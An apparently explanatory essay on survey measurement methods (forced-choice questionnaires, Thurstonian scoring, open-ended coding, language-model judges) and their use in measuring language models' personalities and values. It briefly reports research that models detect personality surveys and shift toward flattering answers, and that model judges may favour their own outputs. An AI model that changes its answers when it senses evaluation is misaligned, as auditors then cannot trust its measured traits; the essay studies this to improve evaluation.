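In the random utility model, an indifferent respondent picks at random, so the picks average out over many probes. In these simulations they didn't, because other details in the description influenced the forced choice between equal options. Ren and colleagues show that this can distort other measurements. They had the models choose between two investment funds for a person with no colour preference, and attached incidental colours to the funds' brochures. The colours alone changed the estimated effect of the person's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

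## Forced-choice questionnaires, relative scores and faking

A hospital hiring ambulance workers may want to measure several attributes at once, and applicants have a reason to distort their answers. The hospital could ask them to rate short statements, such as "Make plans and stick to them", from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Psychologists call this a *Likert scale*, and according to Bürkner it is still by far the most popular way to measure personality traits.

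A forced-choice questionnaire has applicants choose which of several equally flattering statements fits them best. This makes faking harder, but it also makes applicants harder to compare with one another. Much of the research on these questionnaires is about whether a test can prevent faking without making applicants harder to compare.

### What goes wrong with ratings

People use rating scales differently. Some agree with nearly everything, a habit known as *acquiescence*. Others favour the ends of the scale, and others stay in the middle. If one applicant writes 7 to mean "yes" and another writes 5, their totals will differ even if they have the same character.

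Test designers can partly correct for acquiescence with reversed statements, such as "Don't see things through". Someone who agrees with everything then gains points for one statement and loses them for another. Reversal doesn't reduce faking, because an applicant who wants to seem conscientious can easily tell which statements to agree with. Tsaousis and Al-Owidha (2024), in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)*, distinguish "faking good", as job applicants do, from "faking bad", as a defendant might do to seem more disturbed than they are.

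*Socially desirable responding* means giving the answer that makes a good impression rather than the accurate one. This distorts the hospital's shortlist only if some applicants exaggerate more than others, because honest applicants then drop down the list.

A forced choice between statements has no rating scale, so respondents can't agree with every statement or favour the ends of the scale. It prevents faking only if the statements are about equally attractive, so designers use *desirability matching*. They have raters judge how good each statement makes a person look, then group statements with similar ratings.

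### Two applicants, one set of scores

The block below has three statements, each about a different trait.

- Accept people as they are. (agreeableness)
- Enjoy hearing new ideas. (openness)
- Make plans and stick to them. (conscientiousness)

The three statements come from a public pool of personality items. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji had two language models rate the items in the pool for social desirability from 1 to 9, and all three statements averaged 8.75. An applicant marks one statement as "most like me" and one as "least like me". Classical scoring gives 2 points to the trait measured by the first, 0 to the trait measured by the second, and 1 to the trait measured by the unmarked statement.

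Suppose Ruth and Tom both apply. Tom's traits have the same order and spacing as Ruth's, but each is lower.

| | Agreeableness | Openness | Conscientiousness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ratings | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Tom's ratings | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ruth's forced-choice points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tom's forced-choice points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If both answer ten blocks like this one consistently, each gets 20 points for agreeableness, 10 for openness and none for conscientiousness. A third applicant who would rate herself 2, 3 and 4 gets 20 points for conscientiousness, even though Ruth's rating on that trait is higher.

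Classical scoring of forced-choice answers discards the overall level, so Tom and Ruth get identical scores. This is the right result if Tom is simply more sparing with high ratings than Ruth, because it removes a bias. But if he really is less agreeable, less open and less conscientious, it removes the information the hospital wanted.

Scores like these are *ipsative*, meaning they rank traits within one respondent, so they cannot be used on their own to compare respondents. Most employers need *normative* scores, which show where each respondent stands relative to others.

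### What a fixed total does to correlations

The fixed total also distorts the relationships between traits. Let x₁ to x_k be a respondent's scores on k traits. Every respondent's scores sum to the same constant c:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k = c

A constant has no variance, so the variance of the sum on the left must also be zero. The variance of a sum is all the separate variances plus the covariance of every trait with every other. If each trait has variance σ² and the average correlation between traits is r̄, there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average r̄σ². Therefore

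kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0, so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

In a fully ipsative test, the average correlation between trait scores is −1 with two traits, −0.5 with three and −0.25 with five, whatever the respondents are like. In people, desirable traits tend to go together. The human data that Okada and colleagues used to construct artificial respondents give an average correlation of about 0.31 among the Big Five traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), once neuroticism is reversed so that a high score is desirable. A fully ipsative test of the same five traits would give an average of −0.25.

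Few real forced-choice tests are as simple as this example. *It's All Relative* is a meta-analysis of 49 samples of people who took matched tests in both formats. It found meaningfully lower correlations between traits in the forced-choice versions, but the degree of ipsativity varied considerably.

The constant total also affects predictions. It has zero covariance with any outside measure, so the traits' covariances with that measure must sum to zero. If conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings on a five-trait test with equal variances, the other four traits' correlations must average −0.05. A hospital could conclude that open or agreeable medics do slightly worse at the job, even though the scoring method guarantees that at least one trait will correlate negatively with the ratings if another correlates positively.

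Both problems shrink as the number of traits grows, since −1/(k − 1) is only −0.03 with 30 traits. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) explains why more traits help, using the example of a person who is extremely high on one trait and nearly as high on a second. If the test measures only those two, the person always rejects the second trait's statements and gets a very low score for it. With 30 traits, the person chooses those statements over most of the others, so the score is more realistic.

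The comparisons of values in language models have the same limitation. Mahajan and colleagues made each model compare 16 values in pairs, and every comparison had exactly one winner. The resulting ranking can show that a model puts privacy above creativity, but not that it cares more about privacy than another model does.

### Thurstonian item response theory

In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published *Thurstonian item response theory*, a way to estimate normative scores from forced choices. It is a random utility model that also describes where each statement's utility comes from.

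First, each statement i has a utility for the respondent:

t_i = μ_i + λ_i·η + ε_i

Here μ_i is the statement's average appeal, η is the respondent's level on the trait the statement measures, and ε_i is random error with variance ψ_i². The *loading* λ_i is how steeply the statement's utility rises with the trait. "Make plans and stick to them" should have a positive loading on conscientiousness, and "Don't see things through" a negative one.

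Next, the analyst breaks each block into pairs. Ruth's answer to the block of three becomes three binary results: accepting people beats new ideas, accepting people beats plans, and new ideas beat plans. This seems reasonably close to how people answer. Schulte and colleagues describe a study in which participants thought aloud while answering blocks of three. The participants reported comparing the statements in pairs, and 76% had no difficulty keeping all three in mind.

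If statement i measures trait a and statement k measures trait b, the chance of choosing i over k is

P(i over k) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i·η_a − λ_k·η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Finally, software uses many respondents' answers to estimate the loadings and the other properties of the statements, and finds the trait levels that best account for each respondent's choices. It also uses assumptions about how traits vary and correlate in the population.

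This method can recover the difference between Ruth and Tom, which classical scoring can't, because it can weight statements differently. Suppose Ruth is 2 standard deviations above average in agreeableness and 1 above in openness, while Tom is average in agreeableness and 1 below average in openness. Suppose also that the two statements have equal average appeal and that each has a total variance of 1.

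| Loadings of the agreeableness and openness statements | Chance that Ruth picks the agreeableness statement | Chance that Tom does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 82% | 60% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 89% | 34% |

With equal loadings, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits. Ruth and Tom have the same difference, so no statistical model can distinguish them using such pairs. Unequal loadings help somewhat, but *mixed keying*, which pairs a statement with a positive loading and one with a negative loading, helps most. Subtracting a negative loading amounts to adding the traits, so the choice then depends on their sum, which is much higher for Ruth than for Tom.

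### Where the method falls short

Early simulations of Thurstonian scoring were encouraging, but they assumed that statements were unusually strongly related to the traits they measured, with loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. Schulte and colleagues found that loadings in the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire, averaged 0.5. They then simulated respondents with known traits who ranked statements in blocks of three. They varied the number of traits (5 to 30), the number of respondents (100 to 1,000), the loadings, the keying and the correlations between traits.

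With the high loadings, reliability reached 0.8 if the blocks used mixed keying, or if they used *equal keying* (loadings of the same sign) and the test measured at least ten traits. With realistic loadings, reliability stayed below 0.8. In the best realistic case with equal keying, which had 30 traits and 1,000 respondents, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations. An average applicant's 95% interval would then extend 0.90 standard deviations on either side of the mean, a range that contains 63% of the population. With classical scoring, the interval contains about 81%, so the newer method is more precise, but still not precise enough to choose between two similar applicants.

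Each person's overall trait level was also hard to recover. Schulte and colleagues averaged each simulated person's estimated traits and correlated the result with the person's true average. With equal keying, the correlation never exceeded 0.85, even with high loadings and 30 traits, and it was low when the traits were uncorrelated. The scores were therefore still partly ipsative. Most of the information about overall level came from the correlations between traits in the scoring model, and far less from differences in loadings. The estimate of how Ruth compares with Tom therefore relies heavily on which traits usually go together in other people.

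An earlier simulation by the same researchers found that, in equally keyed tests, the standard errors for very high and very low scores were more than twice as large as those for average scores. A hospital using such a test to find exceptional applicants or rule out unsuitable ones would get its least precise estimates for those applicants.

### Mixed keying lets faking back in

Mixed keying conflicts with desirability matching. To pair agreeableness with the low end of openness, a designer might put "Accept people as they are" next to "Am not interested in abstract ideas". Okada and colleagues collected desirability ratings of 8.75 and 3.17 for these statements. Ruth and Tom both want the job, so both will probably choose the first. The 89% and 34% in the table above assume that the statements are equally appealing on average. When one answer is obviously better, both figures move towards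 100%, and the hospital no longer learns anything about either applicant from the pair.

Pairs with mixed keying give accurate scores when people are honest but may be useless when they aren't, whereas equally keyed pairs are harder to fake but give inaccurate scores. Bürkner calls this a paradox of comparative judgments. Jansen and Schulze (2023) reach a similar conclusion in their review of these methods in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, and call mixed keying within blocks counterproductive for a test meant to reduce biased answers.

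One solution is to write pairs with mixed keying whose statements are still equally desirable. This is difficult because a statement describing the worse end of one trait has to sound as good as one describing the better end of another. Bürkner cites some initial evidence that it can be done, but he concentrates instead on improving equally keyed tests through better-chosen loadings and graded answers.

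In *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, Xiao, Liu and Li (2017) suggest adding a few ordinary rating items instead. Ratings give direct information about the level of a trait, so even a few could anchor the scores. In their simulations of tests with two or five traits, the mixed format could outperform pure forced choice, especially on short tests with few traits. They recommend rating items with low social desirability, to give applicants less reason to fake. But their simulated respondents answered honestly, so the simulations don't show how well those items would resist faking in a real job application.

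### How well it works with people

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared people's forced-choice scores in low-stakes settings with scores from real or simulated high-stakes ones. The overall inflation in high-stakes scores had an effect size of 0.06, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

That figure probably makes the format look more resistant to faking than it is. If a test is fully ipsative, a faker who gains points for conscientiousness has to lose them on other traits, so the average change across all traits is zero however much people fake. Employers care mostly about job-relevant traits, and scores on these can rise a lot while the average barely changes.

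Results for single traits are less reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (2021) concluded that the format resists faking, and that *quasi-ipsative* tests, where respondents' totals can vary somewhat, resist it best. But even with quasi-ipsative tests, faking had an effect of 0.49 on conscientiousness, against 1.27 in the comparison. The meta-analysis also found larger effects in experiments than in real hiring, perhaps because experimenters tell participants to fake, while applicants decide for themselves how much to fake.

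Resistance to faking is useful only if the scores still predict outcomes. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, compared the two formats on both validity and faking. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* cites their work and an earlier meta-analysis as evidence that forced-choice scores predict important work outcomes better than ratings do. Jesús Salgado and Gabriel Táuriz also reported an advantage in predictive validity in 2014.

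The individual studies that Schulte and colleagues reviewed are less favourable. Of those comparing Thurstonian scores with ratings, three found equal or somewhat lower validity for forced choice, and one found that forced choice predicted school grades slightly better. In another study, the average correlation with job performance was 0.00 for Thurstonian scores and 0.38 for classical scores from the same questionnaire. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Thurstonian scoring recovers information that classical scoring loses.

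Most of these comparisons took place in low-stakes settings, where respondents had little reason to fake and forced choice had no bias to remove. In a study that Tsaousis and Al-Owidha describe, a forced-choice test predicted harmful behaviour at work whether or not respondents were faking, while a conventional test predicted it only when they were honest. Schulte and colleagues argue that a convincing test of the format would use well-matched statements, real stakes and an outcome measured by another method. As of 2020, they knew of no published study that met all their conditions.

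*Though Forced, Still Valid* (2020), by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, provides better evidence that the two formats measure roughly the same traits. The study compared them both between groups and within the same people. The formats had similar reliability, including on retest, and similar correlations with relevant outcomes. Scores from one also agreed closely with scores from the other. Respondents found forced choice slightly harder but quicker. The study used a different scoring model from Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, so its results don't directly validate Thurstonian scores.

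For Thurstonian scores, Schulte and colleagues list three studies in which average correlations with matching rating scales were 0.62, 0.76 and 0.79. Two tests of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, could not correlate above 0.8. The two higher averages are close to that limit, while the 0.62 makes it more plausible that the formats measure somewhat different things.

### Language models asked to make a good impression

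Developers train most chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, so the models behind them unsurprisingly describe themselves in flattering terms. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models can detect when they are being evaluated with a personality survey and shift their answers towards socially desirable traits. Okada and colleagues later measured this tendency and tested whether forced choice reduces it.

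They first built a questionnaire from 98 statements about the Big Five. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times. As a check, both models rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements, each comparing two different traits. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by an average of 0.03 points on the nine-point scale, and by at most 0.18.

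Okada and colleagues tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They had every model play the same 50 invented personas, whose trait levels they drew at random using realistic human correlations. Each description listed adjectives for all five traits, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to indicate the level. For each persona, the model rated the 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale and also made 30 graded choices between the paired statements. It did both under an instruction to answer honestly and under a "fake-good" instruction to present itself in the best possible light.

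Distortion for each trait was the average shift between the two instructions divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, so a modest shift counts as large if it is very consistent. Nine models and five traits gave 45 shifts to test in each format.

| | Separate ratings | Matched graded choices |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Statistically significant shifts | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
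| Recovery of the assigned traits | Often higher | Usually a correlation of 0.50 or more |

On the rating scales, every model's scores shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, by amounts that Okada and colleagues describe as comparable to those in people told to fake. With matched choices, the shifts were much smaller for most models, though some still showed noticeable distortion. Larger models did not consistently distort less than smaller ones.

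The arithmetic of relative scores may explain part of this improvement. The program had to give at least 40% of the pairs mixed keying, and 12 of the 30 pairs have it. But all 12 pair a neuroticism statement with a statement about another trait, and neuroticism is the only trait where a low score is desirable. For example, "Remain calm under pressure" counts against neuroticism, so it has opposite keying to "Respect others", even though both are flattering. If neuroticism is relabelled as emotional stability, every pair is equally keyed. Schulte and colleagues had warned that reversing a trait in this way only moves the problem elsewhere.

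If a model told to fake improves its persona equally on all five traits, both statements in each pair gain or lose about the same amount of appeal, and the model's choices hardly change. On the rating scales, the fake-good instruction raised all five traits. The drop from 45 significant shifts to 4 could therefore mean that the models couldn't fake, or that they did but the faking couldn't be detected from the scores. A persona that really was better in every respect would be just as hard to detect.

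This may also account for some of the loss in recovery. Because the personas' desirable traits tended to go together, some personas were better than others overall, and relative scores capture little of that difference. If every pair of traits correlated at 0.31, the average in the human data, even an error-free score of each trait relative to the persona's own average would correlate at about 0.74 with the true trait level. The scoring model also treated the traits as uncorrelated, so it couldn't use the correlations between them, which were the main source of information about trait level in the simulations by Schulte and colleagues. Okada and colleagues suggest that some of the loss may also have occurred because the forced-choice version collected only half as many answers.

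They recommend the matched format when a model has reason to present itself well, as in a safety or values survey, and ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions. Relative scores can miss a change that affects every trait, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the matched format alone to determine whether one model is more agreeable than another.

Recovering an assigned persona shows that the questionnaire can detect a profile written into the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has traits of its own, because a model instructed to be "very organised" can choose the statement about making plans by applying that description. Okada and colleagues used personas partly because, without one, there is no known profile to compare the scores with. They treat the scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways under standard prompts, and don't claim that the models have human-like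 dispositions.

A 2025 study by Xiaoyu Li and colleagues, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, also compared the two formats on the Big Five. According to Okada and colleagues' summary, forced-choice results varied less with the model's temperature setting and distinguished more clearly between models. Varying less with temperature shows only that the results are more consistent, since a model could choose the more flattering statement at every temperature.

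The clearer differences between models also have more than one possible explanation. On a rating scale, models trained to be agreeable can all score near the top on every desirable trait, which hides any differences in their profiles. A forced choice can reveal those differences because each model must favour some traits over others, but it would also spread the scores apart if the models were choosing between near-ties based on wording. Okada and colleagues note that existing forced-choice tests for language models often lack careful desirability matching and use simple scoring rules, so some of the apparent differences may come from which statements shared a block.

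## Open-ended answers and the error added by scoring them

Open-ended questions have no answer options, so the choice and order of options can't influence respondents. But somebody has to turn the answers into numbers before anyone can compare respondents, and this adds errors that a ticked box doesn't have.

### What a list leaves out

A list of options contains only what its writer thought of. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office asked residents how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas from earlier consultations. It showed people two ideas at a time and asked which was better, and people could also add their own ideas for others to vote on. Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents.

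The office's ideas were more likely to reach the top ten. Two of its 25 did, or 8%, compared with 8 of the respondents' 464, or less than 2%. (The office had to approve each new idea, so the second percentage should be somewhat higher.) But a survey limited to the office's list would have missed eight of the top ten ideas.

Open answers also indicate what comes to mind first. A medic who responds to "What do you do?" by asking whether the shooting has stopped is thinking about safety before either patient, which a choice between the robber and the clerk can't record. Pollsters often assume that the issues people bring up unprompted are the ones they care about, rather than whatever is in the news or easy to put into words. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested this assumption experimentally and found that, on balance, open answers do reflect people's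 important concerns.

Finally, open-ended answers let respondents give reasons. One medic stays with the robber because "he's already my patient", and another because unloading him might kill him. Only the first reason suggests that the medic values continuing care for an existing patient. A stated reason may not be the cause of the choice, but it distinguishes two respondents whom a forced choice would score identically.

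### The same question with and without a list

Open questions have become much rarer in scientific surveys since the early days of the field. Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, attribute this mainly to the effort of answering open questions and the difficulty of analysing the answers. As Salganik points out, nobody had shown that closed questions measure opinion better.

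Researchers compare the formats with *split-ballot experiments*, which give different versions of a question to comparable samples. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published one about what people most prefer in a job. Some people chose from a card with five options, while others answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give these results:

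| Most preferred in a job | Chosen from the list | In own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not listed | 17.0% |
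| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not listed | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not listed | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers did not fit any of the five listed options. But almost everyone who was shown those options on a card picked one, so a reader could not have told from the closed results alone that the list was incomplete.

Part of the gap may come from how finely the coders sorted the open answers. "Stimulating work", "satisfaction" and "enjoyable work" add up to 53.7%, close to the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the list. Perhaps many people wanted a job they would find rewarding, and "accomplishment" was the nearest option on the card. That wouldn't explain why advancement was almost ten times as popular when people saw it listed.

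Schuman and Presser considered whether they had simply written a bad list. They ran two more experiments with a new list based on answers people had given in their own words. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the popularity of the shared categories still depended on the format.

The effect can be much larger when researchers deliberately list answers that people rarely give. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One version of the question listed four such answers: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. It also said they could name a different problem if they preferred. Even so, 60% picked one of the four, compared with 2.4% who mentioned any of them when there was no list. The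 share choosing public schools rose from 1.2% to 32%.

Listing a popular answer also leads more people to choose it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most in their decision. Among those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% of those asked without a list named it.

One interpretation is that lists distort people's answers. People take a list as a guide to the kind of answer the questioner wants, and they pick from it even when something else matters more to them. Schuman and Scott's result fits this well, since respondents were free to ignore the list and most didn't. The opposite interpretation is that open questions miss some of what people value. Someone who cares a lot about promotion may describe the work itself when asked about a job, because that comes to mind first. A list that includes promotion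 then reminds them that they value it too.

Kalton and Schuman note that an opinion, unlike a person's hourly wage, has no true value that researchers can check elsewhere, so experiments comparing the two formats usually show that answers depend on the format but not which format is better.

Relationships with other variables could offer a better test. In the job experiments, format effects did not cancel out when groups were compared, though researchers often hope they will. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when choosing from the list, but not when answering the open question. In the later experiments, less educated people were more likely to choose security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear trend by education. Schuman and Presser presented indirect evidence that the closed answers are sometimes more valid. In their later book, as quoted by Rosenfeld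 Media, they found no strong support for the idea that open questions are superior, but thought that eliminating them would be a serious mistake. They recommended comparing the two formats when starting research on a new topic.

### Open questions steer people too

The wording of an open question can affect the answers even though it offers no options. In 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to answer one of four open questions (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). The table shows how often people mentioned each of two kinds of problem first.

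| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that almost no Americans considered the environment a priority, and someone who saw only the last, that it was their top priority. The answers are consistent, because the traditional question is about one country at one time, and people seem to have answered it as asked.

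The environment answers in the last version were also somewhat related to what people wanted done. In a telephone survey with the same question, 24% of people who wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into future problems named global warming or the environment first, compared with 11% of people who wanted less effort. An open question can therefore give meaningful answers and still be a poor basis for a general ranking of someone's priorities.

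### Turning words into scores

Suppose 100 medics answer "What do you do?" in the ambulance case and a researcher wants to measure continuing care. There are four steps.

1. The researcher writes a *codebook*, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline answers. Taking the robber and sending for a second ambulance could count as continuing care, as an attempt to help both patients, or as both.
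2. At least two people independently assign codes to the same answers.
3. The researcher checks how well the coders agree, and revises the codebook if they don't agree well enough.
4. The researcher turns the codes into a score, for instance by counting how many of a medic's answers across twelve dilemmas show continuing care.

Two coders who guess will still agree some of the time, so researchers usually report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

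κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict. Here is an example with the 100 medics:

| | Coder B: continuing care | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: continuing care | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: not | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The coders agree on 75 answers. If they had assigned their codes at random in the same proportions, both would have said "continuing care" 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time and both would have said "not" 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%. Chance agreement is the sum, 50%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

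The correction is larger for rare codes. Suppose each coder finds six answers that mention the medic's own safety, but only two answers are marked by both. The coders agree on 92 of the 100 answers, including 90 that neither marked. Chance agreement is 88.7%, so kappa is only 0.29. Reporting only "92% agreement" would hide the coders' disagreement about eight of the 10 answers that at least one of them marked.

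Getting the coders to agree doesn't remove the judgement involved. They disagreed on 25 answers in the table. The share of medics who show continuing care is 65% if the revised codebook counts all 25 and 40% if it counts none, and the coders could reach a kappa of 1 under either rule.

### How scoring error weakens a result

Random scoring errors make correlations look weaker than they are. Let each observed score be a true score plus an error, and assume that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The covariance between two observed scores then equals the covariance between the true scores, because the errors contribute nothing. But errors do increase the spread of each score. With a reliability of r_xx, the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by √r_xx. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

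r_observed = r_true · √(r_xx · r_yy)

Suppose continuing care has a true correlation of 0.50 with how often medics stay with their first patient on shift. If the coded answers have a reliability of 0.6 and the shift records have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.35.

Coding is only part of the reason for that 0.6. A medic might also give different answers on different days. If perfectly coded answers would have a reliability of 0.70, and 85% of the variance in the actual codes reflects what perfect coding would have recorded, the overall reliability is 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60. This makes it possible to compare remedies:

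| Remedy | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Average the codes of two coders | 0.36 |
| Code every answer perfectly | 0.37 |
| Ask twice as many dilemmas, with one coder | 0.39 |

In this example, doubling the number of dilemmas helps more than even a perfect coder would. The last row assumes that a coder's mistakes on one answer are unrelated to their mistakes on the next. If the coder misreads the same medic the same way every time, extra dilemmas won't average the mistake out.

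### Fluency and length

A longer answer is more likely to mention what the coder is looking for, and length depends partly on things unrelated to the respondent's preferences. Kalton and Schuman describe a health study in which interviewers asked people to think carefully, gave them feedback on their answers and had them promise to do their best. Together these techniques increased the number of items in answers to open questions by about a fifth.

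Wordiness is a systematic error, because a wordy respondent is usually wordy every time. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from continuing care and half from wordiness, the two are unrelated, and there is no other error. A retest gives the same scores, so reliability is 1. But the correlation with perfectly recorded conduct on shift falls from 0.50 to 0.50 × √0.5, which is again 0.35. The attenuation formula can't correct for this, because it adjusts only for reliability below 1. If supervisors also prefer articulate medics, wordiness could even inflate the test's correlation with their ratings.

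Blank answers cause a similar problem. *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, a study of university alumni, found that some groups were more likely than others to answer open questions. A list of the concerns respondents wrote down may therefore overrepresent those groups.

Employers use *situational judgment tests* when hiring. Applicants read or watch a scenario from the job and either choose a response from a list or give their own. In *Constructed Response Formats and Their Effects on Minority–Majority Differences and Validity*, Filip Lievens and colleagues (2019) compared multiple choice with written and spoken answers and found that minority and majority applicants' scores differed less when applicants gave their own answers.

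Such a result may occur because multiple-choice tests partly measure reading. An applicant has to read and compare several similar options, which may have little to do with handling an angry customer. Written answers depend on writing skill instead, and spoken answers depend on fluency, so changing the format replaces one unwanted influence with another that may favour different people.

Noisier scoring can also shrink the gap between groups without making a test any fairer. A gap measured in standard deviations is multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, so a true gap of 0.50 appears as 0.47 on a test with a reliability of 0.9 and as 0.39 on one with a reliability of 0.6. To tell whether an open format reduces unwanted influences, an employer needs to know its reliability and how well it predicts performance, as well as the size of the gap.

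### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model, called a *language-model judge*, to sort or score free-text answers. The researcher puts the codebook and an answer in the prompt, and the model returns a code. This makes very large projects feasible, but the judge needs the same checks as a human coder.

Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, used GPT-3.5 to analyse real dilemmas from Reddit's advice forums. The model identified the two options in each post and listed the pros and cons of each. A second program measured how closely these matched 207 attributes from earlier research, such as safety, tradition and money. These scores predicted what other people would choose in the same dilemmas better than models based on the unstructured text, demographics or personality did, which is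 good evidence that the scoring kept much of what matters for the choice.

Bhatia and colleagues also had people check the model's output for 100 randomly selected dilemmas. They judged 95.5% of the options and 90.3% of the reasons to be accurate. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure agreement between independent coders. Someone who approves a plausible summary may not notice that an important reason is missing.

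Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, may also have raised these figures. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reverse statement. A stricter check would have people extract the reasons without seeing the model's version and then compare the two.

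In a further test, people saw two reasons and picked the one that better reflected a given attribute. Their choices matched the program's scores 98.5% of the time. But Bhatia and colleagues chose each pair to include one reason that the program scored as similar to the attribute and one that it scored as dissimilar, so the test doesn't measure how well the program handles borderline cases.

Language-model judges have biases of their own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the researchers also found that judges could favour an answer because of its position or length, and saw some signs that judges favoured their own answers. In one test, they padded answers by adding a reworded copy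 of a list already in the answer. Two of the three judges preferred the padded version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Newer judges may do better, and researchers can easily check by repeating the test with whichever judge they use.

An average level of agreement can hide errors that affect some respondents more than others. Suppose two language models both show continuing care in half of their answers. A judge codes the first model's answers correctly, but misses a fifth of the cases in which the second model shows continuing care, because that model expresses it less directly. The scores are then 50% and 40%. The judge was wrong on only 5% of all the answers, yet the scores show a difference that doesn't exist. The same judge would reproduce this difference if run again, and a second judge with similar training might too. Even when judges agree,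 their coding therefore still needs to be compared with people's coding for each model being tested.

### Mapping free text back onto a list

Some researchers ask an open question and then have a judge match the answer to prepared options. Matching makes the answers easy to count, but it can discard the information the open question was meant to collect. If the only options were "robber" and "clerk", a judge would discard the second ambulance, just as a forced choice does.

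Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *D2VBench* that an earlier benchmark, NaVAB, is still in essence a multiple-choice test. NaVAB matches each free answer to one of two reference answers with opposing values. Their own benchmark has 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible actions. Two judge models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, match a free answer to every action that fits it.

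In one dilemma, a pesticide dealer wants to replace the family business's highly toxic products with safer ones. The toxic products have polluted rivers and poisoned villagers, and the government will ban them within three months. But farmers distrust the safer products, the dealer's father objects and other dealers threaten a boycott. A model might recommend switching immediately, starting with a few willing farmers, or switching only if the government offers compensation. If the only options were "switch" and "don't switch", a judge would probably code all three answers the same way. A judge who can select one or more of four options has 15 possible codings instead of two, which can preserve more of the differences between answers.

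Still, a fixed list limits what the judge can record. Language models drafted the four actions and people revised them, and the judge has to assign an answer that nobody anticipated to the nearest match. The multiple-choice question remains, but the judge answers it instead of the model being tested.

*D2VBench* also scores the reasoning. Each option comes with about 13 points that a good answer might cover, concerning consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility. For each matched option, the judges check which points the answer covers, and the basic score is

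score = (points covered / points available) × 100

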